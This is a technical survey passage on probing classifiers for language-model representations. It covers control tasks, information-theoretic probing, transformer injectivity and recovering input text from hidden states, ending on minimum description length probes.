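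*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out the argument for a classifier without a bias. Suppose we know the number of separable labellings for $N$ points in $n$ dimensions, $C(N,n)$, and we add one more point. Each separable labelling of the old points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with both labels if some separating surface can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt will then put the point on either side. Making the surface pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N,n-1)$ such labellings, and

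$$C(N+1,n) = C(N,n) + C(N,n-1)$$

A bias works like one extra dimension in which every point has the value 1. For a linear probe with a bias on vectors of $d$ entries, the share of all $2^N$ labellings that it can fit is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

This is also the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ fair coin flips. For four points in a plane, that means at most two heads in three flips, which has probability 7/8. So a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings of the corners of a square, all except XOR and its opposite.

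When $N = 2(d+1)$, there are $2d+1$ flips, and "at most $d$ heads" means more tails than heads, which happens exactly half the time. The smaller version of BERT has vectors of 768 entries, so a linear probe on it can fit half of all two-way labellings of 1,538 points. This share falls sharply around that number of points. The probe can fit every labelling of 769 or fewer points and more than 99.9% of the labellings of 1,400 points, but fewer than one in 10,000 of the labellings of 1,700 points.

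The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that points that violate this have fewer separable labellings. Real word vectors are not spread out like random points. The theorem also concerns two labels and perfect separation, so it doesn't predict the 71.2%, which came from 45 tags and included many errors. But it shows that a probe with no hidden layer can memorise over a thousand arbitrary labels if its input vectors have enough dimensions. In English text, a probe doesn't need to memorise many more than that to do well on a control task, because common words such as "the" and "of" make up a large share of the tokens.

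A probe can fit its training labels and still do poorly on held-out data. If someone gives 1,538 unrelated sentences random labels and trains a linear probe on their BERT vectors, the probe may well fit all of them and still score 50% on new sentences. Scoring on held-out data exposes this kind of memorising, but it misses memorised labels for items that appear again in the test. A control task catches these. For example, "love" appears in both training and test sentences, so a memorised tag for "love" improves the test score.

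An experimenter can also keep a probe from scoring well by memorising words by making sure that no word type appears in both the training and test sets. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word, does this and argues that control tasks therefore don't apply to its experiments. That seems right, since a probe that had memorised every training word could still only guess on the control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses both approaches in its experiments on Pythia models. In its syntactic tasks, words recur between training and test, so the control probe can score highly by memorising them. In its tasks about short word sequences, no sequence recurs, so memorising them doesn't help.

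### Learning from the neighbouring words

A probe might also learn a grammatical task by combining a word with its neighbours. Suppose the vector for "love" in "they love the sea" also encodes the previous word, "they". A probe can then learn from its training labels that "love" is a verb after "they", even if the network never represented verbs. A linear probe can do this too, by raising the score for verbs when the previous word is "they".

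Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained MLP probes with 64 hidden units to identify the word at a given distance from a token, out of 8,282 possible words. From BERT's third layer, the probes correctly identified the next word 62.3% of the time. Their best score for the previous word was 51.2%, and for words three steps away it was 14.7%. From BERT's input layer, where vectors don't yet depend on the sentence, they scored between 6% and 12%. From ELMo's first layer, they scored about 44% for the words on either side.

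They propose that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should first rule out what they call the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. Control tasks can't rule it out. Their random labels depend only on the word itself, so the control score doesn't measure how well a probe can combine a word with its neighbours. A highly selective linear probe could still be learning grammar from context.

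Zhang and Bowman's comparison is better evidence, because their untrained network made neighbours easier to identify than the trained one did but gave worse tagging. Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that the trained network may simply store the context in a more useful form. For example, a vector might show that the previous word was one of a group of similar words without showing whether it was "they" or "we". But a network that groups words by how people use them has already learned much of what linguists mean by part of speech. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves describe a continuum between vectors that contain nothing useful and vectors that directly represent the grammar, so there may be no sharp line between the context-only hypothesis and its alternative.

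They also tested whether small training sets favour representations that encode grammar. If BERT's sixth layer encodes dependency relations, its advantage over the input layer ought to grow as the probe gets fewer examples. But when the probe had to name the relation between two words, the input layer did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer did better only with more. In a brief look at the errors, they found that probes on the input layer learned the simplest relations faster, such as the one between "the" and its noun, probably because words are easier to recognise there.

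This seems to contradict Zhang and Bowman, who found that small training sets favoured trained networks. However, their baseline was a random network, while BERT's input layer consists of trained word embeddings. Their smallest training set was also larger, at about 400 sentences with a label for every word. At that size, their best network's first layer scored 94.8%, against 89.7% for its trained embeddings. The two results are consistent if context helps with a few hundred labelled sentences but not with a few hundred labelled words.

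Kunz and Kuhlmann give another reason for caution about very small training sets. When they doubled the length of ELMo's word embeddings by repeating each vector, which adds no information, the embeddings overtook ELMo's first layer for training sets of up to 2,048 examples. With all the training data, the repetition made almost no difference.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to how control tasks work. Giving each word type a single label removes ambiguity, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb. The best possible probe for such a task has no trained weights. It looks up the label each word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Doing well on a control task therefore requires only memorisation, and choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel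 and colleagues question penalising memorisation, since people also learn words by memorising them.

The lookup argument is a good reason not to treat selectivity as a measure of a probe's quality. It also shows that low selectivity doesn't mean a probe solved the real task by memorising, because the control task only shows what the probe was able to memorise. On the Penn Treebank, giving each word its most frequent tag is right about 90% of the time. The default MLP had a selectivity of only 4.5 but scored 97.3%, so it must have used something besides a memorised tag for each word.

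Whether memorising matters depends on the claim. It doesn't matter to Pimentel and colleagues, who want to measure information and see no difference between learning a task and finding the structure. But if the claim is that the network learned part of speech, a probe that has memorised the tags weakens the evidence. An untrained network and a most-frequent-tag baseline measure the probe's own contribution more directly than selectivity does. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scores 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging, only 0.9 points above the untrained network. With a bilinear probe for dependency edges, the same layer's advantage is about 10 points.

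The two sides also disagree about what the MLP's errors mean. Hewitt and Liang noticed that it often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." They suggest that the MLP combined signs that a word is plural with signs that it is a name, which the linear probe was less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so relying on the linear probe would create more misunderstandings. Hewitt and Liang don't test their explanation, and the example can't show which probe reflects ELMo better.

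A more serious problem for control tasks emerged when Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used a language model as its own probe in *Probing via Prompting*. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and it had to answer with the special symbol assigned to the correct tag. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix, a set of vectors equivalent to 200 extra tokens at the start of the input. They then repeated the experiment with random weights in place of GPT-2's.

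| Probe | Real tags, GPT-2 | Control, GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three probes, at 19.80 points compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. It looked like the best probe on the random-network test because it learned almost nothing from random weights. Control accuracy fell for all three probes when the network had random weights, although Hewitt and Liang had argued that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since the labels are random. GPT-2 had not been trained on the random labels, but it had learned word representations that made it easier for a probe to match words with labels.

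On the trained GPT-2, prompting learned arbitrary tags for three quarters of the tokens, more than either of the other probes. So its failure on random weights doesn't show that it is a weak probe, although the paper describes it as learning much less on its own than the others. The paper plausibly explains that the prefix steers the model's own computation, and a model with random weights has no useful computation to steer. Both tests therefore measure the probe and network together and can't cleanly separate their contributions.

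This also complicates comparisons between layers. A layer can have higher selectivity because it represents part of speech better, or because it makes individual words harder to recognise. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a token's own word was easiest to recover from BERT's input layer and became steadily harder to recover until the eleventh of its twelve layers. So selectivity can rise through the layers even if accuracy on the real task stays the same.

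### Control tasks in recent research

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Igbo. They trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on seven language models and found positive selectivity at every layer in all the languages except Igbo. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and peaked later. They take this as evidence of where the models store syntax, but the pattern could partly arise because later layers retain less information about word identity. Assigning a control label to each word type didn't suit named entities, which can span several words, or news topics, which describe a whole article, so for those tasks they compared against networks with random weights instead.

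Other researchers have applied the idea to repeating features other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to tell successful from failed states in a language model's written reasoning. Because success rates vary with position in the reasoning, a probe might do this by recognising a state's position. In one of the paper's controls, every state at a given position gets the same random label. In another, the real labels are shuffled among the states at each position, so a probe can only learn that position's success rate. The paper measures accuracy as the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

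*Refit the Probe* (2026) also shuffles labels, swapping whole label sequences between inputs in tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. On that task, control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while real probes scored at least 99.97%. Each label keeps its position in the sequence, so this control is a good test of whether position alone explains the score. It tests how much the probe can memorise only if the same inputs recur in the test data.

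Barez and colleagues define a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning that the inputs or their types must recur in both training and test. They say that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each multiple-choice question a random answer letter and reports that its linear probes beat this control by more than 25 points at one position in a vision-language model. If no question appears in both training and test, even a probe with unlimited memory would score at about chance (25%) on the control. Selectivity would then equal accuracy on the real task minus chance, and low control accuracy would not show that the probe was too weak to memorise.

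A control can expose a misleading score even when only the set of possible answers recurs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes on six language models for a task about the colours of objects, which has about eight possible answers. The right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in every model, but a probe could score this well by simply listing the common colours. Control probes did as well or better in all six models. For the base version of Llama, they scored 88.2%, against 82.4% for the real probe, so the paper rejected the apparent success. A baseline that always guessed the most common colours would probably have revealed the problem too.

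## Does a contextual representation hold as much information as the sentence?

Researchers use control tasks to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the representation and how much from the probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this distinction disappears if the aim of probing is to measure information. They also prove that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, provided no two tokens ever share a vector. If they are right, we don't need to train a probe to know how much information the vectors contain.

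### How a probe's loss limits mutual information

Write $T$ for a token's tag and $R$ for its vector. Their mutual information is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The first term is the entropy of the tag. The second is the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the tag that remains for someone who has the vector and knows $p(t \mid r)$, the true probability of each tag given each vector.

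Nobody knows those true probabilities. A probe gives an estimate of them, $q(t \mid r)$, and its average cross-entropy over all the tokens that could occur splits into two parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\log_2 q(t \mid r) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\log_2 p(t \mid r)}_{H(T \mid R)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and is never negative. This follows from the logarithm being concave, which makes the average of $\log_2(q/p)$ at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, and that is at most $\log_2 1 = 0$. So a probe's cross-entropy can't be lower than the true conditional entropy, and

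$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Suppose "love" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. For half of its vectors, the tag is 90% likely to be "noun", and for the other half it is 90% likely to be "verb". The tag's entropy is 1 bit and its conditional entropy given the vector is 0.47 bits, so the vectors hold 0.53 bits about the tag. A probe that always gives the likelier tag a probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits. The estimated information is then 0.36 bits, which is too low by exactly the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, 0.17 bits.

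The inequality is about an average over all possible tokens, which experimenters estimate from held-out ones.

Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be too low, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argue for always choosing the best-performing probe. A large probe trained on little data may do worse on held-out tokens than a small one, so the best probe isn't necessarily the biggest. For each of their estimates, they trained 50 MLPs of various sizes and depths and kept the one that did best on validation data.

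### Is "the probe learned the task" a separate possibility?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. The probe learns from its training labels which vectors go with which tags, but at test time it receives only the token's vector, so anything it can infer about that particular token comes from the vector. On this view, learning the task means bringing $q$ closer to $p$, so a probe that has learned the task better gives a more accurate measure of what the vectors hold.

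Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

They point out that a low loss can come from high mutual information or from a low KL divergence, and they equate a low KL divergence with the probe learning the task.

The algebra is right, but a probe still can't make up for information that the vector lacks. The KL divergence can't be negative, so no amount of learning can push the expected loss below $H(T) - I(T;R)$. In the example with "love", that limit is 0.47 bits. The equation does show that when the same kind of probe has a lower loss on one representation than on another, the first representation may hold more information or the probe may fit it better.

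### The proof

A word's tag $T$ depends on which word in the sentence we mean, so let $S$ be a sentence with one word marked, such as the first "love" in "love is blind and love is kind". The network computes that word's vector $R$ from $S$. The claim is that if no two marked sentences share a vector, then $I(T;S) = I(T;R)$.

The data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio used to explain why information can't increase from layer to layer, gives half of the proof. The network's only source is $S$, so $R$ can't hold more information about the tag than $S$ does:

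$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

For the other half, imagine an enormous list of every marked sentence with its vector. If no vector appears twice, anyone with the list can look up a vector and find the sentence it came from. So $S$ can also be computed from $R$, and the same inequality applies in the other direction:

$$I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$$

The two can only both be true if the quantities are equal.

We can also calculate what is lost when some marked sentences do share a vector. The information that $S$ and $R$ together hold about $T$ can be added up in either order:

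$$I(T;S) + I(T;R \mid S) = I(T;R) + I(T;S \mid R)$$

The term $I(T;R \mid S)$ is zero, because the vector adds no information about $T$ once the sentence is known. The loss, $I(T;S) - I(T;R)$, is therefore $I(T;S \mid R)$, the information about $T$ that the sentence adds once the vector is known. If "love" had the same vector in "love is blind" and "love is kind", this loss could still be zero, because "love" is a noun in both. Rare collisions would also lose little information, so the conclusion can hold at least approximately even if the assumption behind it fails.

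### One vector or the whole sequence

Pimentel and colleagues state their theorem for the whole sequence of vectors, one for each token. It applies equally to vectors that ignore context, such as fastText's, as long as every word type has its own vector, because one can then recover the sentence word by word.

A part-of-speech probe usually takes only one vector as input. For the theorem to apply to such a probe, the vector for "love" has to identify the entire sentence and the word's position in it. The paper's uniqueness assumption ensures this by requiring different vectors for any two tokens in different sentences or positions. BERT could satisfy this assumption, because above the input layer each of its vectors depends on the words on both sides.

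In GPT-style models, only the last token's vector can hold as much information as the whole sentence. These models are causal, meaning that a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it can hold at most the information in the text up to that point. If "love" is the first word, it has exactly the same vector in "love is blind", where it is a noun, as in "love your neighbour", where it is a verb, so no probe can use that vector to tell the noun from the verb.

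### Do different inputs always get different vectors?

Pimentel and colleagues defend the claim that different sentences have different contextual representations. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so they consider it infinitely unlikely that two sentences would share one. They add that even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would never coincide.

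This shows that there's enough room for every token to have its own vector, but not that a network gives each token a different one, because a network's vectors aren't independent random draws. If all the network's weights were zero, every sentence would get the same vectors. Some ordinary components, such as the normalization step in a transformer, also map many different inputs to the same output.

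Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a causal transformer gives every prompt up to a fixed maximum length a different vector at its last token.

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights.
2. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series, as polynomials and exponentials do. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A curve drawn on a sheet of paper is an example, since it has no area.
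3. To rule out "zero everywhere", it's enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. If they differ at the last position, the vector can simply be that token's embedding plus its position. If they first differ earlier, an attention head can copy the differing token to the end.
4. Random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing on a set of measure zero. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so this holds for all pairs at once.
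5. A step of gradient descent stretches and bends the space of weights, but it can't squash a region that has volume onto a set that has none, except at points that themselves have measure zero. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

The theorem covers causal models, so it doesn't directly justify the assumption for BERT or ELMo, the models that Pimentel and colleagues had in mind. A similar argument might work for BERT, which has much the same components. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from hidden states to a causal model's output probabilities. If the extension is correct, the model's next-token probabilities also identify the whole prompt.

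Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in six trained language models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They also took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. Rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits didn't produce collisions either.

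The distances between vectors are sometimes small, though. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, compared with 0.62 in the last layer. The theorem requires only that the vectors differ, but a probe that had to give that first-layer pair different labels would need to react to a tiny change, which is hard to learn from examples.

### Getting the text back

If vectors identify their text, it should be possible to recover the text from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the vectors for every position at one layer. At the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model and keeps the one whose vector matches. The second vector depends only on the first two tokens, and the first is now known, so SIPIT can find the second in the same way. It repeats this for each position to the end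 of the prompt.

SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, though in the worst case it tries every token in the vocabulary at every position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's vectors in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so recovery didn't depend on the text making sense. SIPIT also recovered all 50 test prompts on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with the models' weights rounded to 4 bits.

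Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released SIPIT code on 100 other GPT-2 prompts and recovered all of them. Their own method adjusts an artificial embedding until it reproduces the target vector, then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimization steps. It failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, used another method that takes a whole sequence of vectors and recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly, but recovered none after adding noise tailored to the model.

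All of these methods work from a sequence of vectors. The last vector is enough according to the theorem, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the text from it alone to future work. Earlier methods start from a single vector for a whole text. In VEC2TEXT, as Słowikowski and Majewski describe it, a trained model repeatedly revises its guess at the text to bring the guess's embedding closer to the target. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) trains an inverter and a corrector of this kind for commercial embeddings from OpenAI and Mistral. Nikolaou and colleagues note that such methods usually recover the text only approximately and can't guarantee an exact result.

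Recovering the text also differs from predicting its grammar. SIPIT succeeds because it can run the model on any candidate and check the result. A probe doesn't run the model, so it has to learn to predict grammar from labelled vectors alone.

### Finite precision

The proofs treat the entries of a vector as real numbers with infinitely many digits. Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the limits of floating-point numbers. Those limits make the uniqueness assumption false for long enough texts.

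A vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries. If each entry is stored in 16 bits, the vector can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token in a prompt can carry about 17 bits, and there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors. Some of these prompts must therefore share a last-token vector. But most of them are gibberish, so the texts people actually write might still all have different vectors.

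Some collisions, or near-collisions, involve much simpler text. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that certain different sequences give last-token vectors that are arbitrarily close together. At the low precision modern models often use, the model can't respond differently to such sequences, so it makes mistakes in tasks like counting and copying. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, because the distance between the vectors can shrink towards zero without reaching it.

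von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested how much rounding the vectors can take. If the two closest vectors in a set are a distance $m$ apart, moving every vector by less than $m/2$ can't make any two of them coincide. He rounded the last-token vectors that Llama and Qwen models computed for texts drawn from a pool of 100,000. There were no collisions at 16 bits or 8 bits. At 4 bits he found 1,713 colliding pairs for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in the deeper layers. He also found that, in the hardest cases, changing a token moved the last vector less in longer prompts.

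Von Strauss rounded the vectors, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights. Rounding the vectors merges any that were close, while rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose vectors can still be far apart. Von Strauss also notes that training on real hardware falls outside the theorem, because the weights have finite precision and some common training steps, such as clipping gradients, aren't smooth.

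The assumption seems close enough to true for a typical probing experiment. The texts are mostly single sentences, experimenters usually store each vector component in at least 16 bits, and a few collisions would hardly change the mutual information.

### Control functions and gain

For their own baseline, Pimentel and colleagues change the vectors and keep the real tags. A control function $\mathbf{c}$ removes information from a representation. Theirs replaces the contextual vector of "love" with a vector for the word type "love", so that everything about the sentence disappears. The gain is the information that is lost:

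$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

The entropy of the tag cancels, so the gain also equals the uncertainty about the tag given the word-type vector minus the uncertainty given BERT's vector.

To estimate it, they train one probe on vectors from multilingual BERT and another on word-type vectors, then subtract the BERT probe's cross-entropy from the other probe's. They try two main kinds of word-type vector, fastText and one they call one-hot, which starts as a random vector for each word type and is trained along with the probe.

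They did this for part of speech and for dependency labels in eleven languages. A dependency label names the relation between a word and its head. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love". To predict dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of both the word and its head. The table's figures are in bits, and its percentages are shares of the entropy.

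| Task | Entropy | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Left given one-hot | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.41 (11.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.82 (27.0%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.52 (17.1%) |
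| Dependency labels, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 (12.2%) | 0.89 (19.9%) |
| Dependency labels, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 (1.2%) | 0.89 (22.4%) |

For part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, with the largest gain in Korean. For dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in all eleven, with the largest gain in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT holds at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part of speech is a poor test of contextual vectors.

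The 12% figure understates BERT's advantage because it is a share of the total entropy, and knowing the two words alone removes most of that entropy. Uncertainty about English dependency labels was 1.00 bit given fastText and 0.45 bits given BERT, so BERT removed more than half of what fastText left. BERT's accuracy was also much higher, at 91% compared with 78%.

The negative gain for Turkish looks impossible, because the data processing inequality says that removing information can't help. But that applies to the true gain. The estimate includes the errors of both probes:

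$$\text{estimated gain} = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{fastText}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}}$$

The estimated gain was −0.13 bits, so the probe on BERT's vectors must have been at least 0.13 bits further from the ideal than the probe on fastText's, leaving aside sampling error in the test set. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Turkish had about 38,000 training tokens and English about 204,000, but the amount of data can't be the only factor, because Marathi had only about 3,000 and a positive gain.

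The same equation weakens the case for using the best-performing probe. A better probe always gives a better estimate of the information in one representation. But the estimated gain is the difference between two such estimates, so it can be too high or too low, and improving only one probe may make it less accurate.

The two controls show how large these errors are. If no two word types share a fastText vector, fastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word exactly and hold the same information about its tag, so the true gain over each must be the same. For Turkish part of speech, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits over fastText and 0.52 bits over one-hot vectors. The difference of 0.65 bits comes entirely from the probes. A one-hot probe has no basis for predicting the tags of words missing from its training data, whereas fastText learned its vectors from a large amount of unlabelled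 text, so a new word's vector can resemble those of words in the probe's training data.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz claim that the two kinds of control amount to the same thing. If selectivity is measured in cross-entropy, it's the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task. Writing $C$ for the control label, this is

$$\big[H(C) - I(C;R) + \mathrm{KL}_C\big] - \big[H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_T\big]$$

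They assume that the control labels are independent of the vectors, which makes $I(C;R)$ constant. The two entropies are also constant, which leaves $I(T;R)$ plus a difference between two KL divergences. The estimated gain has the same form when the control removes all information about the tag. They conclude that the errors of the two methods differ only by irrelevant terms.

However, the controls in the original papers don't meet these assumptions, because they deliberately preserve the word's identity, which the proof assumes is lost. Hewitt and Liang's labels are fixed for each word type, so anyone who can recover the word from its vector also knows its label. FastText vectors are also informative, since the probe extracted at least 3.22 of the 3.61 bits from them for English.

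Assuming that the vector determines the control label repairs the algebra. Then $I(C;R) = H(C)$, these two terms cancel, and the difference becomes $I(T;R) - H(T) + \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T$. This has the same form as before, but $\mathrm{KL}_C$ now measures how badly the probe memorises arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang intend the control task to reveal this, whereas Pimentel and colleagues regard it only as estimation error.

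Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the criteria in practice. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Zhu and Rudzicz say the criteria "highly agree" because these correlations are about as high as those between accuracy-based and cross-entropy-based versions of the same criterion, but those are also very low, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. The results suggest that the choice of probe depends heavily on which criterion the experimenter uses, even when two criteria are supposed to measure the same thing.

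### What the theorem can't distinguish

Suppose a table assigns every marked sentence its own random vector. No two sentences share a vector, so by the theorem the vectors hold as much information about part of speech as the sentences do. Anyone with the table could look up which sentence a vector belongs to and work out the tag.

A probe doesn't have the table. It can memorise the vectors in its training data, but the vector of a new sentence is unrelated to them. On held-out English sentences, it could do no better than predict each tag at its usual frequency, which gives a loss of about 3.61 bits. The experimenter would then estimate the mutual information at zero, although it is as high as it can be, and the KL divergence accounts for the whole difference.

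So the theorem doesn't distinguish a trained network from a table of random numbers. It doesn't distinguish a trained transformer from an untrained one either, because the injectivity proof already applies to the random initial weights. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, the information is still there. That's correct for the last-token vectors their theorem covers, within the limits of precision. Their claim that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation is much more doubtful, because if every representation contains everything in the input, finding some of it there isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

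By the equal-information theorem, two representations that both identify the marked sentence have the same $H(T)$ and $I(T;R)$, so only the KL term in the probe's loss can differ. When a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, or on one BERT layer than on another, it has come closer to the ideal predictor with the data it had. The comparison shows how easily that kind of probe can learn from each representation, even if the experimenter reports it as an amount of information.

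This puts the argument for the strongest probe in an odd position. The argument is valid: to estimate mutual information, choose the probe with the lowest held-out loss. But if the vectors are unique, that mutual information is a fact about English and not about BERT. With perfect probes, the gain would be

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;S \mid W)$$

where $W$ is the word type. This is how much the rest of the sentence tells us about a word's tag once we know the word. Pimentel and colleagues say this themselves, and conclude that perfect probes would give insights into language but none into the representations.

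The strongest probe is still useful when we want to know what anyone could extract from a representation. Słowikowski and Majewski study systems that send hidden states to a remote server on the assumption that nobody can recover the original text from them. To test that assumption, we should use the best attack available. Most probing studies are meant to find out what the network has computed from its input, and a probe that can perfectly recover the input doesn't help with that.

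*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar point about invertibility. It notes that language models aren't invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because their components aren't, but that all of them are invertible on a limited set of inputs. Neither sense distinguishes one model from another, so the paper counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inverse in practice.

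Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers study how easily information can be extracted from a representation, rather than focus on the size of the probe or the amount of information. They expect better representations to make probes easier to learn. They don't offer a measure of ease, and they warn that the number of layers in a probe isn't one, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is large enough.

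## Can the effort a probe needs be measured?

Suppose Alice has a set of word vectors with their part-of-speech tags, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If the vectors make the tags easy to predict, a short message is enough. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes the length of this message, called the codelength, as a measure of how well the vectors encode the tags.

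If Alice and Bob shared a trained probe, Alice could send each tag in $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability the probe gives to the right tag. The length of the message would be the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the tags. But Alice trained the probe on the tags Bob is missing, so the message must also contain what Bob needs to reproduce the probe. A probe that fits the tags by memorising thousands of separate words needs a long description. The codelength therefore depends on both how well the probe predicts and how much it had to learn.

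### Sending the weights

In a variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. She and Bob first agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over possible weights, and weights that are likely under the prior are cheap to send. Exact values would be wasteful, because many weights can change a little without affecting the predictions. Alice instead chooses a distribution $\beta$ over the weights, which is narrow for a weight that has to be precise and wide for one that doesn't. The codelength is

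$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\log_2 \frac{1}{q_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1)} + \dots + \log_2 \frac{1}{q_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is a vector, $y_i$ its label and $\theta$ the weights, drawn from $\beta$. The KL divergence is the cost of the weights, and the rest is the cost of the labels.

Suppose a single weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\beta$ is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 2.8 bits to encode. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 increases this to 6.1 bits. A weight that the probe doesn't need adds no bits, because $\beta$ can equal the prior. Training minimizes the total bits for the weights and labels, so extra precision is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights.

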